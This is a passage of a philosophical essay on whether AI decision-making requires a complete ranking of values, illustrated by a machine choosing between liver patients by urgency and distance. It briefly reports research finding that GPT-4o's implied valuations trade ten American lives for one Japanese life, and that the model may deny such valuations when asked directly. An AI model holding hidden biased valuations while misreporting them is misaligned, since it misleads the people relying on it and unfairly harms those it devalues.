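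Even if a model passed every test for completeness, that would not show that human values have a complete ranking, because its training may have rewarded it for always picking a side. People could also have complete preferences even if the goods themselves had no complete ranking. And a complete ranking can be badly wrong about what things are worth. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They say the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly.

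### Doesn't acting reveal a trade-off anyway?

A defender of utility functions can reply that incommensurability makes no difference in practice. The machine has to do something with the liver, and whatever it does implies a rate of exchange between urgency and distance. The two patients score the same when the penalty is 1.5, so the machine acts as if the penalty were below 1.5 if it chooses the distant patient and above 1.5 if it chooses the nearby one. On this view, designers who refuse to set a weight still build one in without seeing it.

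However, a single choice reveals very little. Wang gives the example of somebody who travels to Lisbon instead of Barcelona. They may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and reasoned their way to a preference, but the trip is the same in each case. If the machine chooses the distant patient on Monday and the nearby one in an identical case on Thursday, no single penalty fits both decisions.

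A machine that tosses a coin whenever the permissible penalties rank the patients differently can look like one that has a fixed penalty of 1.5 and is therefore indifferent between them. Raising the distant patient's urgency from 36 to 37 distinguishes the two, because the patients' scores are then equal at a penalty of 1.75 instead of 1.5. The machine with the fixed penalty would now choose the distant patient every time, while the other would still choose each patient half the time. A machine can therefore act without having a fixed trade-off.

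If the machine behaves consistently, an observer can eventually work out its penalty for distance to within a narrow range. That number describes the machine's policy, but it doesn't show that there is a correct penalty, just as the British habit of driving on the left doesn't show that the left is the better side.

The reply is right, though, that patients live with the results of a policy whether or not anyone meant it as a judgment of value. If 900 of a thousand livers go to distant patients, the hospital should know this and be able to say who chose the policy and whether the same people keep losing. It isn't enough to answer that the options were unranked, because incommensurability permits only a limited range of weights. A penalty of 20 points per 100 km would let a mildly ill patient next door take a liver from a dying one in the next city, and no pluralist would defend weights that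 trade ten American lives for one Japanese life.
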